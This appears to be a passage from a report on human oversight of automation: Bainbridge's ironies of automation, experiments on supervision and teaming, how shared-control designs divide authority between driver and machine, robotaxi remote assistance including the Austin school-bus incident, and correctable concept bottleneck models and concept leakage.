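In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and flight decks to argue that monitoring an automated system is hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs and little support for them.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

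Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. She also usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

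She also lacks the up-to-date knowledge of the process that comes from controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within seconds can't do this. The automation may even have hidden a developing fault from her by compensating for it until it no longer could. Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

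Bainbridge argues that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail when it differs from the computer's decision.

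That conclusion is too strong when the person has private information, as with the tax refund. The caseworker doesn't need to calculate better than the system to know that u is wrong. Bainbridge's argument applies fully when the supervisor has the same information as the machine and less ability to process it.

Some proposed remedies are simple. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is cheap and easy, the system should shut itself down. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of deteriorating gradually. But these measures cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because their operators get less practice dealing with alarms. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes a related "automation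 conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

### What the experiments found

Bainbridge argued from experience and earlier research and did not measure the loss of skill. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic with the help of automation. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one of the two aircraft higher. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. Over three half-hour sessions, the automation in each group worked as intended on 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the students had to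 find and resolve.

The students whose automation normally resolved aircraft conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed, but they did not fix significantly fewer. The other group raised more false alarms. A 12-second delay could matter a great deal in air traffic control but might not matter in a benefits office.

The experiment compared more automation with less. It had no group working entirely without help, so it doesn't show that supervising is worse than doing the task oneself. The automation also failed in one of every five conflicts, far more often than a good industrial system would, and this may have kept the students more alert than Bainbridge's operators. The results fit poorly with the idea that people miss failures because they have too little to do. Students were less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed when their workload was above their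 own average, or when they were more tired than usual.

The slower recovery fits a broader pattern. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others in which more automation went with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer awareness and recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes work by Kaber and Endsley in which people performed best with low to intermediate automation, while full manual control worsened both performance and workload.

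Other researchers have found gains from more automation. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 41 people who each flew four simulated missions with four drones, classifying soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. In one mission they classified every soldier themselves, and in another the drones offered advice. Under "consent", the drone filled in an answer and the person confirmed or changed it. Under "veto", the drone recorded its answer and the person could change it afterwards, which is closer to level 7 than to the veto window of level 6. People performed better and had less stress and a lower workload under consent and veto than in the other two missions, although stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent.

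These findings are consistent with the slower recovery in the air traffic experiment. Rebensky and colleagues studied performance over whole missions, where the lumberjack pattern predicts gains, while Griffiths and colleagues studied the moments when the automation had missed something, where it predicts losses. Whether the gains or the losses matter more depends on how often a system fails and how much harm a late response does. The main improvement in the drone missions came with consent, when the person was still a gate, before the move to veto made her a switch.

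### Supervisor or teammate?

If people lose awareness because they only watch, one solution is to give them part of the task. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares supervision with human-machine teaming, in which a person and an AI system share a task and divide it differently as circumstances change. The paper concentrates on defence and on systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data and usable for many tasks.

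Supervision has four reported weaknesses. First, supervisors lose awareness of the situation. According to the US Army, operators of the American Patriot missile system commonly lost track of what was in the air. Second, a fixed division of tasks breaks down when conditions change. Third, people come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while. Finally, supervisors tend to focus on whether the system performs and neglect whether its actions are lawful and ethical.

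Foundation models make supervision harder because they process more data than anyone can follow and their behaviour varies, so a supervisor doesn't know what an anomaly would look like. Tsamados and colleagues add that people must constantly prompt and check these systems, which hardly fits the idea of a supervisor watching a machine run by itself. That was truer of the chatbots of the time than it is of AI agents that carry out long tasks alone.

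The supervisor's power has been called "negative control", because she acts only to correct something that has gone wrong. A teammate would have "positive control" and contribute to the system's behaviour throughout. For positive control to work, person and machine need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, and they have to tell each other about malfunctions and changes of plan. Each must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it is noticeable. They also need conventions built up through repeated practice.

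The evidence that teaming gives people better control is thin. Tsamados and colleagues concede that researchers have mostly studied how well teams perform, not how well people control the machine. They cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them in laboratory simulations, and call for tests in real settings.

Even if the tests turn out well, teaming is also in tension with Baum and Laux's account. It keeps the person engaged by making her a participant, but the more closely her understanding matches the machine's, the less she can check it independently. A caseworker who worked through every file with the scoring system might catch more wrong deposits than one who only monitored its flags, but the office would still need someone else to ask whether the two were treating applicants fairly.

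## How do shared-control architectures divide authority between person and machine?

When a driver and a machine both steer a car, the design has to settle whose command counts, because the front wheels can point in only one direction at a time. Engineers do this in several ways, which leave the driver with very different amounts of power.

Sheridan and Verplank, who published the ten-level scale of automation, also distinguished trading control, where person and machine take turns, from sharing control, where both act at once. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) uses "shared control" only for the second arrangement. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reverses the two definitions, which shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. Here, "shared control" covers both arrangements.

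### Taking turns

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one ahead, is an example of traded control. The driver switches it on, takes her foot off the pedal, and brakes to take back control. At any moment either she or the machine has full authority over the speed, so the difficult part is the handover between them.

According to Abbink and colleagues, trading control works well when the person has enough time to get back into the task, because she can safely attend to something else until she is needed. But the system has to detect every situation that requires her and alert her soon enough. Cruise control often can't do this, because its limits shift with the conditions. Bad weather degrades its tracking, and in a sharp bend or a roundabout it may suddenly lose track of the car ahead. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so a driver who needs five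 seconds to work out what is happening travels 150 metres before she responds.

Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and require the driver to take over when those conditions end. The driver then has only seconds to recover the awareness she lost while supervising.

Handovers can be a nuisance even when they succeed. Abbink and colleagues describe a trial in dense traffic around Minneapolis and Saint Paul in which drivers had to disengage and re-engage the cruise control each time their speed dropped below 40 miles per hour. They also had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. Drivers preferred an accelerator pedal that used the same sensors but pushed back against the foot, mainly because the constant switching annoyed them.

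### Blending two commands

A blend lets both parties steer all the time. Wang and colleagues give the usual rule, which in simpler letters is

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

where h is the person's command, m is the machine's, u is what the vehicle does, and a is the person's share, between 0 and 1. The rule suits steer-by-wire cars, in which a computer sits between the steering wheel and the front wheels.

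Suppose a is 0.5 and the driver sees debris that the car's sensors have missed. She commands −10 degrees, a swerve to the left, while the machine commands +2. The car steers 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4 degrees, less than half the swerve she wanted. To get −10, she would have to command −22, since 0.5 × (−22) + 0.5 × 2 = −10.

| Person's share, a | Result when she commands −10 | Command she needs to get −10 |
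|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −7.6 | −13 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −22 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −58 |
| 0 | +2 | none is enough |

Nobody does this arithmetic in an emergency, and it may not help anyway. If the furthest left she can command is −20, the car will never steer further left than −9. The calculation also assumes that the machine holds its command at +2. A controller that measures the car's actual steering and corrects it could respond to her −10 by commanding +14, and the car would steer to +2 as if she had done nothing.

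A blend can also produce a movement that matches neither the person's command nor the software's. If a wheelchair user steers 10 degrees left to avoid a post and the software steers 10 degrees right, an equal blend sends the chair straight into the post.

Abbink and colleagues conclude that mixing commands in this way inherently gives the machine final authority over steering. That is a little too strong for the formula alone, because a driver with enough steering range can overcome a machine command that stays constant. But with a fixed share below 1, she influences the steering and can't rely on being able to override the machine.

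For the driver to override the machine, the design has to let a, her share of control, rise to 1. This could happen when she turns the wheel with more than a set force, so that her command of −10 is carried out in full whatever the machine commands. The threshold has to be low enough for a weak or startled driver to reach and high enough that a bump in the road doesn't trigger it. If a jumps from 0.5 to 1, the steering lurches from −4 to −10, so a gradual rise may be safer. A switch is less ambiguous than a threshold, but she has little time to find it during a swerve. With either one, the designer must also decide when to give the machine its share back.

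Some systems change the division of authority automatically. Wang and colleagues describe designs that do this when the driver's state suggests she needs help. This is sensible if she is falling asleep, but if the software misclassifies an unusual but correct swerve as a sign of confusion, it takes authority away from her when she is right.

A fixed blend of human and machine control is less troubling where nobody would want to override the machine's part. In experimental systems for heart surgery, the robot moves the instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon works on a steady image of the heart. The surgeon has no reason to object to this added motion as long as the tracking works, but she can't feel the motion and may not notice when the tracking fails.

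### Forces through the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both push on the same control, whose position determines what the vehicle does. The driver feels the machine's command as a force in her hands.

A simple form of shared control works like a spring that pulls the steering wheel toward the machine's target angle. If the spring has stiffness k, a driver who holds the wheel at −10 degrees when the target is +2 has to resist a turning force of 12k. With k at 0.1 newton metres per degree, that is 1.2 newton metres, a light push. With k at 1, it is 12 newton metres. Either way, the car steers to −10 if she can hold the wheel there, so she doesn't need to turn it further to compensate for the machine. A stiffer spring makes the machine harder to override, but limiting the motor's force to less than the weakest driver can resist would ensure that every driver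 can do it.

Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, describe lane-keeping assistants that steer the car back when it drifts out of its lane, which the driver can override by applying extra force to the wheel. They also describe an experimental car modelled on horse riding. A rider leaves more to the horse by loosening the reins and takes charge by tightening them, and the driver of this car likewise takes over gradually.

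Two orthopaedic surgery robots show how much design changes a person's role, even when the robots work from similar plans. With ROBODOC, the surgeon selects the implant and its position before a joint replacement. The robot then mills the bone by itself while she supervises and can abort. With the later RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutter herself throughout and feels resistance only if it begins to leave the planned area.

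People can respond to force without first reading or interpreting anything, but force is a poor way to give reasons. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen can tell that the machine is resisting her steering, but not whether it has detected a cyclist or misread a shadow. Abbink and colleagues doubt that pedals, wheels and joysticks can convey such reasons. They also warn that people may come to depend on the guidance, and that fixed guidance can harm skill learning because the learner practises a task that differs from the real one.

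Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous haptic control outperformed switching between manual and automatic driving, and others in which it reduced drivers' workload. But Abbink and colleagues, several of whom build such systems, admit that they and other researchers have mostly tested them in the conditions they were designed for. It was therefore unproven in 2018 whether shared control solves the known problems of traded control. Testing this would require conditions in which the machine reaches its limits, because that is when the driver's share of the authority matters.

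### Goal, manoeuvre and movement

So far the driver and the machine have been competing over an angle, but people can also share control over where to go or when to change lanes. Abbink and colleagues divide a task into four levels, each of which hands a goal down to the next:

- **Strategic:** turning a destination into a route and a series of manoeuvres, such as merging at the next junction.
- **Tactical:** breaking a manoeuvre into stages, such as checking that the next lane is empty and matching its speed.
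- **Operational:** holding the speed, distance or position that the current stage requires.
- **Execution:** moving the wheel and pedals.

At each level, the person or the machine may be in control, or they may trade or share control. A driver using cruise control chooses the following distance (tactical), and the machine maintains it (operational). The user of a brain-controlled wheelchair may be able to signal only "turn left at the next opening", so she shares the tactical decision while the chair does the steering. Sharing that decision works only if the chair indicates its choice early enough for her to overrule it.

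Whether a driver overrides or intervenes depends on the level at which she acts. If she grabs the wheel during an automatic lane change, she overrides the movement. If she cancels the lane change with the indicator and the car works out a new path in its old lane, she has intervened, because the system recomputed the movement from a different goal. Changing the goal usually takes less effort and driving skill, but she still depends on every level below it, so a better goal won't help if the car has misjudged where its lane is.

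The topology also suggests controls that hardly exist yet. For example, an indicator lever could stiffen when the next lane is occupied. The driver would feel this resistance at the tactical level, before she starts to turn and while she still has time to think, instead of feeling a tug on the wheel when she is halfway across the line.

### Who corrects whom?

A hierarchy of levels shows where the two parties meet, but it doesn't settle who prevails when they disagree. Cimolino and Graham come closer to that question. They classified 55 shared-control systems, from wheelchairs and surgical robots to video games, along four dimensions:

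- **Role:** whether the AI supports the person in her tasks, takes over tasks she delegates, does tasks she can take back, combines delegating and taking back, or has tasks of its own.
- **Supervision:** whether the AI corrects the person, the person corrects the AI, both do, or neither does.
- **Influence:** whether each party's commands respond to the other's.
- **Mediation:** whether the system combines the two commands or selects one.

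Their classification shows that the machine corrects the person more often than the reverse. The AI supervises the person in 23 of the 55 systems, the person supervises the AI in nine, and each supervises the other in six. The remaining 17 have no supervision. The AI supervises the person in all nine mobility aids, because their designers expected users to make steering mistakes and relied on the software to prevent collisions.

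Who has authority depends on supervision as well as mediation. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and an experimental lane-keeping assistant both select one command and drop the other. In the Tesla, the driver supervises and can take back control. The lane-keeping assistant ignores the driver's steering when that steering might take the car out of its lane or make it unstable. Selecting one command gives either the driver or the machine a complete override, and the supervision dimension shows which.

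Combining the person's commands with the machine's is just as ambiguous, because the machine can alter every command a person gives and still leave her in charge if it changes only the parts she didn't intend. All eight surgical systems in the survey combine commands. One of them, Micron, filters tremor out of the surgeon's hand movements by removing only the fast component, so her deliberate movements pass through.

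### A machine that acts only when its action is worth more

The wheelchair and the lane-keeping assistant need a rule for when to overrule the person. A rule that fires too often takes over the task, and one that fires too rarely doesn't prevent accidents. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, proposed that the machine should step in only when its action is better whatever the person is trying to do. They call the person the pilot and the machine the copilot. (The "interventional" in the method's full name, interventional diffusion assistance, refers to the copilot stepping in. In the terms used here, the copilot overrides the pilot.)

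They tested the method by having people play Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags can be in any of nine places, and the copilot isn't told which. The method has three steps.

1. An expert program learns the game by trial and error, with the flags visible. It also learns to estimate the value of any action, meaning the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing expertly afterwards.
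2. The expert plays until there are 10 million records of situations and actions. The researchers delete the landing place from the records and train the copilot on them. The copilot takes the pilot's action, adds random noise to it, and removes the noise in steps that bring the action closer to something the expert would do.
3. During play, the system compares the pilot's action with the copilot's at every time step, once for each possible landing place. It uses the copilot's action only if that action has the higher value for all of them.

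The comparison gives a score:

A = (places where the copilot's action is better − places where the pilot's is better) / all places

Suppose the pilot thrusts hard to the left and the copilot's gentler action would be better for eight of the nine possible destinations. Then A = (8 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.78, and the pilot's action is kept because she may be heading for the ninth. If her action would flip the craft over, the copilot's is better for all nine, so A = 1 and the copilot's action replaces hers.

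Earlier copilots corrected every action by a fixed amount, much like blending human and machine input in fixed proportions. Eight people played under each arrangement without being told which was active.

| | Landed at the flags | Crashed or flew out of bounds | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
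| Copilot only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The always-active copilot prevented the most crashes, but it failed in more than a quarter of the games by keeping the craft in the air until time ran out or by bringing it down in the wrong place. The selective copilot allowed more crashes but achieved far more successful landings. Players found it easier and felt more in control with it than with the always-active copilot, and they rated the effect of their own inputs about as highly as when they played alone.

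Simulated pilots gave similar results. One that sometimes acted at random landed successfully in 21 percent of games on its own, 75 percent with the constant copilot and 83 percent with the selective one. In another task, the same kind of pilot moved a robot arm to targets. It reached 1.6 targets a minute on its own, none with the constant copilot and 3.3 with the selective one.

McMahan and colleagues also proved that the method does no worse than a nearly perfect pilot, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is very bad. The proof doesn't cover the people in between, and it relies on the expert's values. Relying on those values is also a weakness in how the method divides authority. When A is 1, the player can't override the system, however sure she is. That hardly matters in a game where the list of goals is complete, but the method protects a person's private knowledge of her goal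 only if that goal is on the list. A real pilot might want to land far from every listed place to avoid people on the ground, and the system could treat her choice as a mistake for every listed goal.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, present a way to check whether a given division of powers can be safe. They run a computer simulation of human thinking, derive a simplified model of the driver from it, and treat driving as a game between the modelled driver and the automation. They then calculate whether the automation has a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If it doesn't, designers can refine the model or give the automation more powers, such as emergency braking in addition to a warning.

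This moves the question of authority to the design stage. So far they have tried it on one simplified driving scenario, without yet using the step that refines the model. The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the model, and it covers whether the machine has enough power to keep the car safe, not whether the person has enough power to correct the machine. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) starts from the person's side. Its fourteen design rules include "defer to people" and making technology no more assertive than it needs to be.

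### Answering a car's questions

Driverless taxis and trucks on public roads already divide the work differently. When the software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it sends a question to a person in an office, who answers while the software keeps control of the driving. In the notation used earlier, the person supplies part of z, the intermediate values, and the software computes the vehicle's movement from them.

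Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones at a construction site and may send a remote agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. The agent can see live video and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording. Besides answering questions, agents can tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one case, an agent's guidance helped a car use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street.

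The car doesn't have to follow the advice. It keeps evaluating the scene while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. Other companies describe similar limits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility, in the same set of letters, said that its agents suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals, and that the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions. Tesla's operators, by contrast, can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

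Delay is one reason for remote agents to send answers instead of steering commands. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds before an agent abroad sees the image, and the reply takes time too. This would be a serious handicap for someone steering, but it matters much less for someone reporting which lane is closed, because the answer will still be true a second later.

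The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that the companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay. These figures cover only the connection, not the time a request waits for a free agent or the time the agent needs to understand the scene, which are probably much longer. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving depends on it.

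Staffing sets another limit. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. That is nearly three times the 15 drones one operator could efficiently supervise in the study mentioned earlier. The ratio is possible because the agents don't continuously watch any car. They aren't supervisors in the sense used here, because a car that makes a mistake without detecting uncertainty doesn't send them a question. After a shooting in Austin, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) pointed to the limits of such systems when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

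A low ratio of agents to cars also works only if the cars don't all need help at once. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 140 a minute, which is enough if cars get stuck for unrelated reasons. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many cars to request help at the same time. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that the spike in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

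A vehicle that gets no answer usually stops. Aurora says a truck without a reply would do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. One stopped vehicle is a small problem, but dozens of them at dark junctions can block a city's streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculated that agents may have reached the cars during the outage but been unable to recommend anything the cars would accept. Waymo instead cites the backlog. The design does make the commentary's explanation possible, because a car that can reject an agent's advice can do so even when the advice is good. An agent who sees that the road is clear may then have no way to get the car moving.

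### Who was in control?

People can misjudge who or what is in control even when the equipment works. In what researchers call mode confusion, someone acts as if a system were in one mode while it is in another. The survey by Cimolino and Graham describes a camera drone that flies back to a set location if it loses the pilot's signal for more than three seconds. When the connection returns, the pilot can switch this function off, but first she has to realise that the drone is flying home and not responding badly to her stick. A driver has the same problem if she believes her cruise control is still following a car it lost in the last bend.

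Abbink and colleagues want the person and the machine each to sense directly how the other is affecting the control, without waiting to see how the vehicle moves. In steering, a force on the wheel provides this information. Remote assistance has no equivalent, and a case from Texas shows how unclear the division of control can become without one.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other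 vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car had behaved correctly until a human agent intervened and gave it one false intermediate value, which was enough to change its movement. The agent was in Michigan, but distance is an unlikely explanation for the error because the car was standing still. The agency had not yet determined the cause when it published these findings.

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on the assurance. A car can reject advice that contradicts what it has clearly detected, but it asks for help when it has not detected something clearly. It then has little evidence to check the answer against, so there is reason to expect the safeguard to be weak. A designer could guard more strongly against wrongly passing than against wrongly waiting,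 for instance by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, since an unnecessary wait only delays the car.

A remote agent can do even less in a collision. When a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself, according to the NTSB. The agent acted afterwards, calling the emergency number and later directing the car to the curb. The student reported minor injuries.

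Waymo maintains that the car is in control at all times. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that whenever the car asks for help, one could instead treat it as dropping for tens of seconds to a lower level of automation, at which a human has to supervise the driving. The remote agent might then count as a driver. In Austin, the agent's one-word answer did decide whether the car moved, which is a large part of what a driver does. But ordinary agents cannot brake the car. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special response team can move even a stopped vehicle, so an agent who notices a second too late that an answer was wrong can only send further advice.

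## How can a model be built so that people can correct its intermediate steps?

Waymo's remote agents can tell a car which lane the cones are closing because engineers built the software to accept that answer. The caseworker at the benefits office can correct u for the same reason. Most neural networks aren't built to accept corrections to their intermediate steps. A network that grades knee x-rays turns pixels into thousands of internal numbers and then into a grade, so a radiologist who suspects that it mistook a smudge for a bone spur wouldn't know which number to change.

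A concept bottleneck model is designed with an intermediate step that people can correct. It first predicts a set of features that people can name, called concepts, and then computes its result from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisits this older idea and gives a simple recipe for turning an ordinary neural network into such a model.

### Training on named concepts

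Each training example must be labelled with the correct result and the correct value of every concept. For a set of 36,369 knee x-rays, the concepts were ten features that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For a set of 11,788 bird photographs, they were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The designers resize one layer of the network to have one unit per concept, then train the network with penalties for wrong concepts as well as wrong results.

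In the notation used earlier, g computes the concepts z from the image x, and f computes the result y from z. After training, the model predicts the concepts, so nobody has to label them. A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can intervene by replacing it, and f then recomputes y.

A correction works only because f depends on z alone. Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predicted the concepts as a side task. These networks identified more birds correctly than the bottleneck did, but changing one of their predicted concepts doesn't affect the result, which is computed without it. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy in these tasks. Its best version misidentified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network, and graded x-rays slightly more accurately.

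### What one correction does

Suppose the benefits office buys a model that reads an applicant's scanned papers and looks for two concepts, a large deposit (c1) and a letter that explains it (c2). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes

score = 2c1 − 2c2 − 1

and a positive score means "yes, flag the file".

The first file contains a large deposit and no letter, so the correct values are (1, 0), but the model predicts (0, 0). The score is −1, so the file gets no flag. When the caseworker corrects c1 to 1, the score rises to +1 and the file is correctly flagged.

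The second file contains both the deposit and the letter, and the model again misses both. The score is −1, so the model correctly raises no flag, but only by luck. If the caseworker notices the deposit and corrects only c1, the score rises to +1 and the model flags an applicant who has explained everything.

| Truth | Model predicts | Caseworker corrects | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | nothing | −1 | no flag, wrong |
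| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | c1 | +1 | flag, right |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | nothing | −1 | no flag, right by luck |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | c1 | +1 | flag, wrong |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | c2 | −3 | no flag, right |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | both | −1 | no flag, right |

Every entry the caseworker made in the two files was correct. In the second file, the model had both concepts wrong, but the errors cancelled each other out and the result was right. When she corrected only one of them, the result became wrong. She can avoid this by checking every concept, which is easy when there are two but tedious when there are 112.

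Koh and colleagues simulated human corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the true values from the labels. On average, these corrections improved the model's predictions. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected groups of related attributes in random order, and it took several groups to produce a large gain.

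The way f was trained also affects how well it handles corrections. If it was trained on the true concepts, it works well with a person's corrections but less well with the imperfect values that g supplies. On the x-rays, the version trained this way was slightly worse than the others without corrections and the best once all ten concepts had their true values. In another version, both parts were trained together with little weight on the concepts, and inserting true values made its grades slightly worse.

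### Information that bypasses the concepts

Replacing a model's concept values with the true ones can do harm if the model's values carry more information than the concepts' names suggest. While a model runs, these values are usually numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the office's model gives c1 = 0.9 and c2 = 0.45. The screen rounds these and shows a large deposit and no letter. The score is 1.8 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the model doesn't flag the file. If the caseworker confirms both concepts, the values become 1 and 0, the score rises to +1, and the model flags the file even though she agreed with everything on the screen.

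The 0.45 may only reflect uncertainty, but f can also learn to use other information contained in these in-between values. For example, a letterhead that happens to be common among honest applicants might raise c2 from 0.1 to 0.45. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can make the model more accurate, but the caseworker can't see the letterhead's effect, and she removes it whenever she changes c2.

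*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests for leakage with a benchmark of invented robots. The researchers set a rule that assigns each robot to one of two types based on its body parts. They rounded each model's own concept predictions to yes or no and fed them back in. This corrected no errors, but in models whose concepts software had chosen or labelled, it lowered accuracy about as much as inserting the true values did. One model, trained on concept labels from an image-and-text model, fell from 71.9 to 53.6 percent accuracy, little better than chance, when the researchers replaced all its uncertain concept predictions with the true values.

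A bottleneck can also have so many concepts that it restricts nothing. Suppose an ordinary network computes its result as 3p + q from two internal numbers, p and q. A designer inserts two "concepts" that are arbitrary mixtures of them, c1 = p + q and c2 = p − q. The final step can still compute 3p + q as 2c1 + c2, so the accuracy is unchanged whatever the designer names c1 and c2. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that with enough concepts, even a random concept layer allows high accuracy. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts match their labels.

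Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) illustrate the problem in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* by masking the parts of a hummingbird in a photograph that showed certain concepts. The scores for several of those concepts rose instead of falling, and the model still named the species correctly. Their remedy is a training penalty that encourages the network to keep the internal features behind each concept together. Models trained this way responded more strongly to corrections. This is useful only if the corrections are right, since wrong ones would probably have more effect too.

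Another remedy, from *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), is to penalise the amount of information that the concepts contain about the image. This raised accuracy on the bird photographs for every type of model tested, in one case from 64.4 to 69.1 percent, but on a set of animal photographs it helped some types and hurt others.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use words instead of numbers for the intermediate step. One model describes the image in several captions, software removes the class names, and a second model classifies the captions without seeing the image. The researchers call this design free of leakage by construction. The captions can't carry hidden numbers, but they can still mention a background that happens to appear with one species. If a person corrects only the description of the beak,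 the background stays in the caption and can still affect the classification.

Automatic checks of whether a concept has a single meaning are still rough. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compared two such checks with the judgments of 45 people on 60 concepts. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Missing concepts and long lists

A person can't correct a concept that isn't on the model's list. In the robot benchmark, a robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. One concept list instead named the six foot shapes in the training pictures, but 40 percent of the test robots had other shapes. For those robots, every foot concept is false whether the feet are pointy or flat. With every concept corrected, the bottleneck model correctly classified 77 percent of those robots and 92 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 86 percent, compared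 with 92 percent for a fully corrected model with the complete list and 88 percent for an ordinary network without concepts.

Koh and colleagues discuss a side channel that gives f the image directly. This can restore missing information, but it weakens corrections because f may still use the image to infer the concept that a person has changed. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass extra information along with the concepts, and none beat the ordinary network when the concept list was incomplete.

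People can also add the missing concept themselves. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces f with a language model that reads the concepts as words. In one example, the system mistakes a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet until the user mentions a forward-arching feather on the bird's head, which wasn't among the concepts. With such a system, the caseworker could write that an applicant missed his reports because he was in hospital, instead of overriding the flag. But she would find it harder to predict her sentence's effect, because a language model has no formula where she could look up the sentence's weight.

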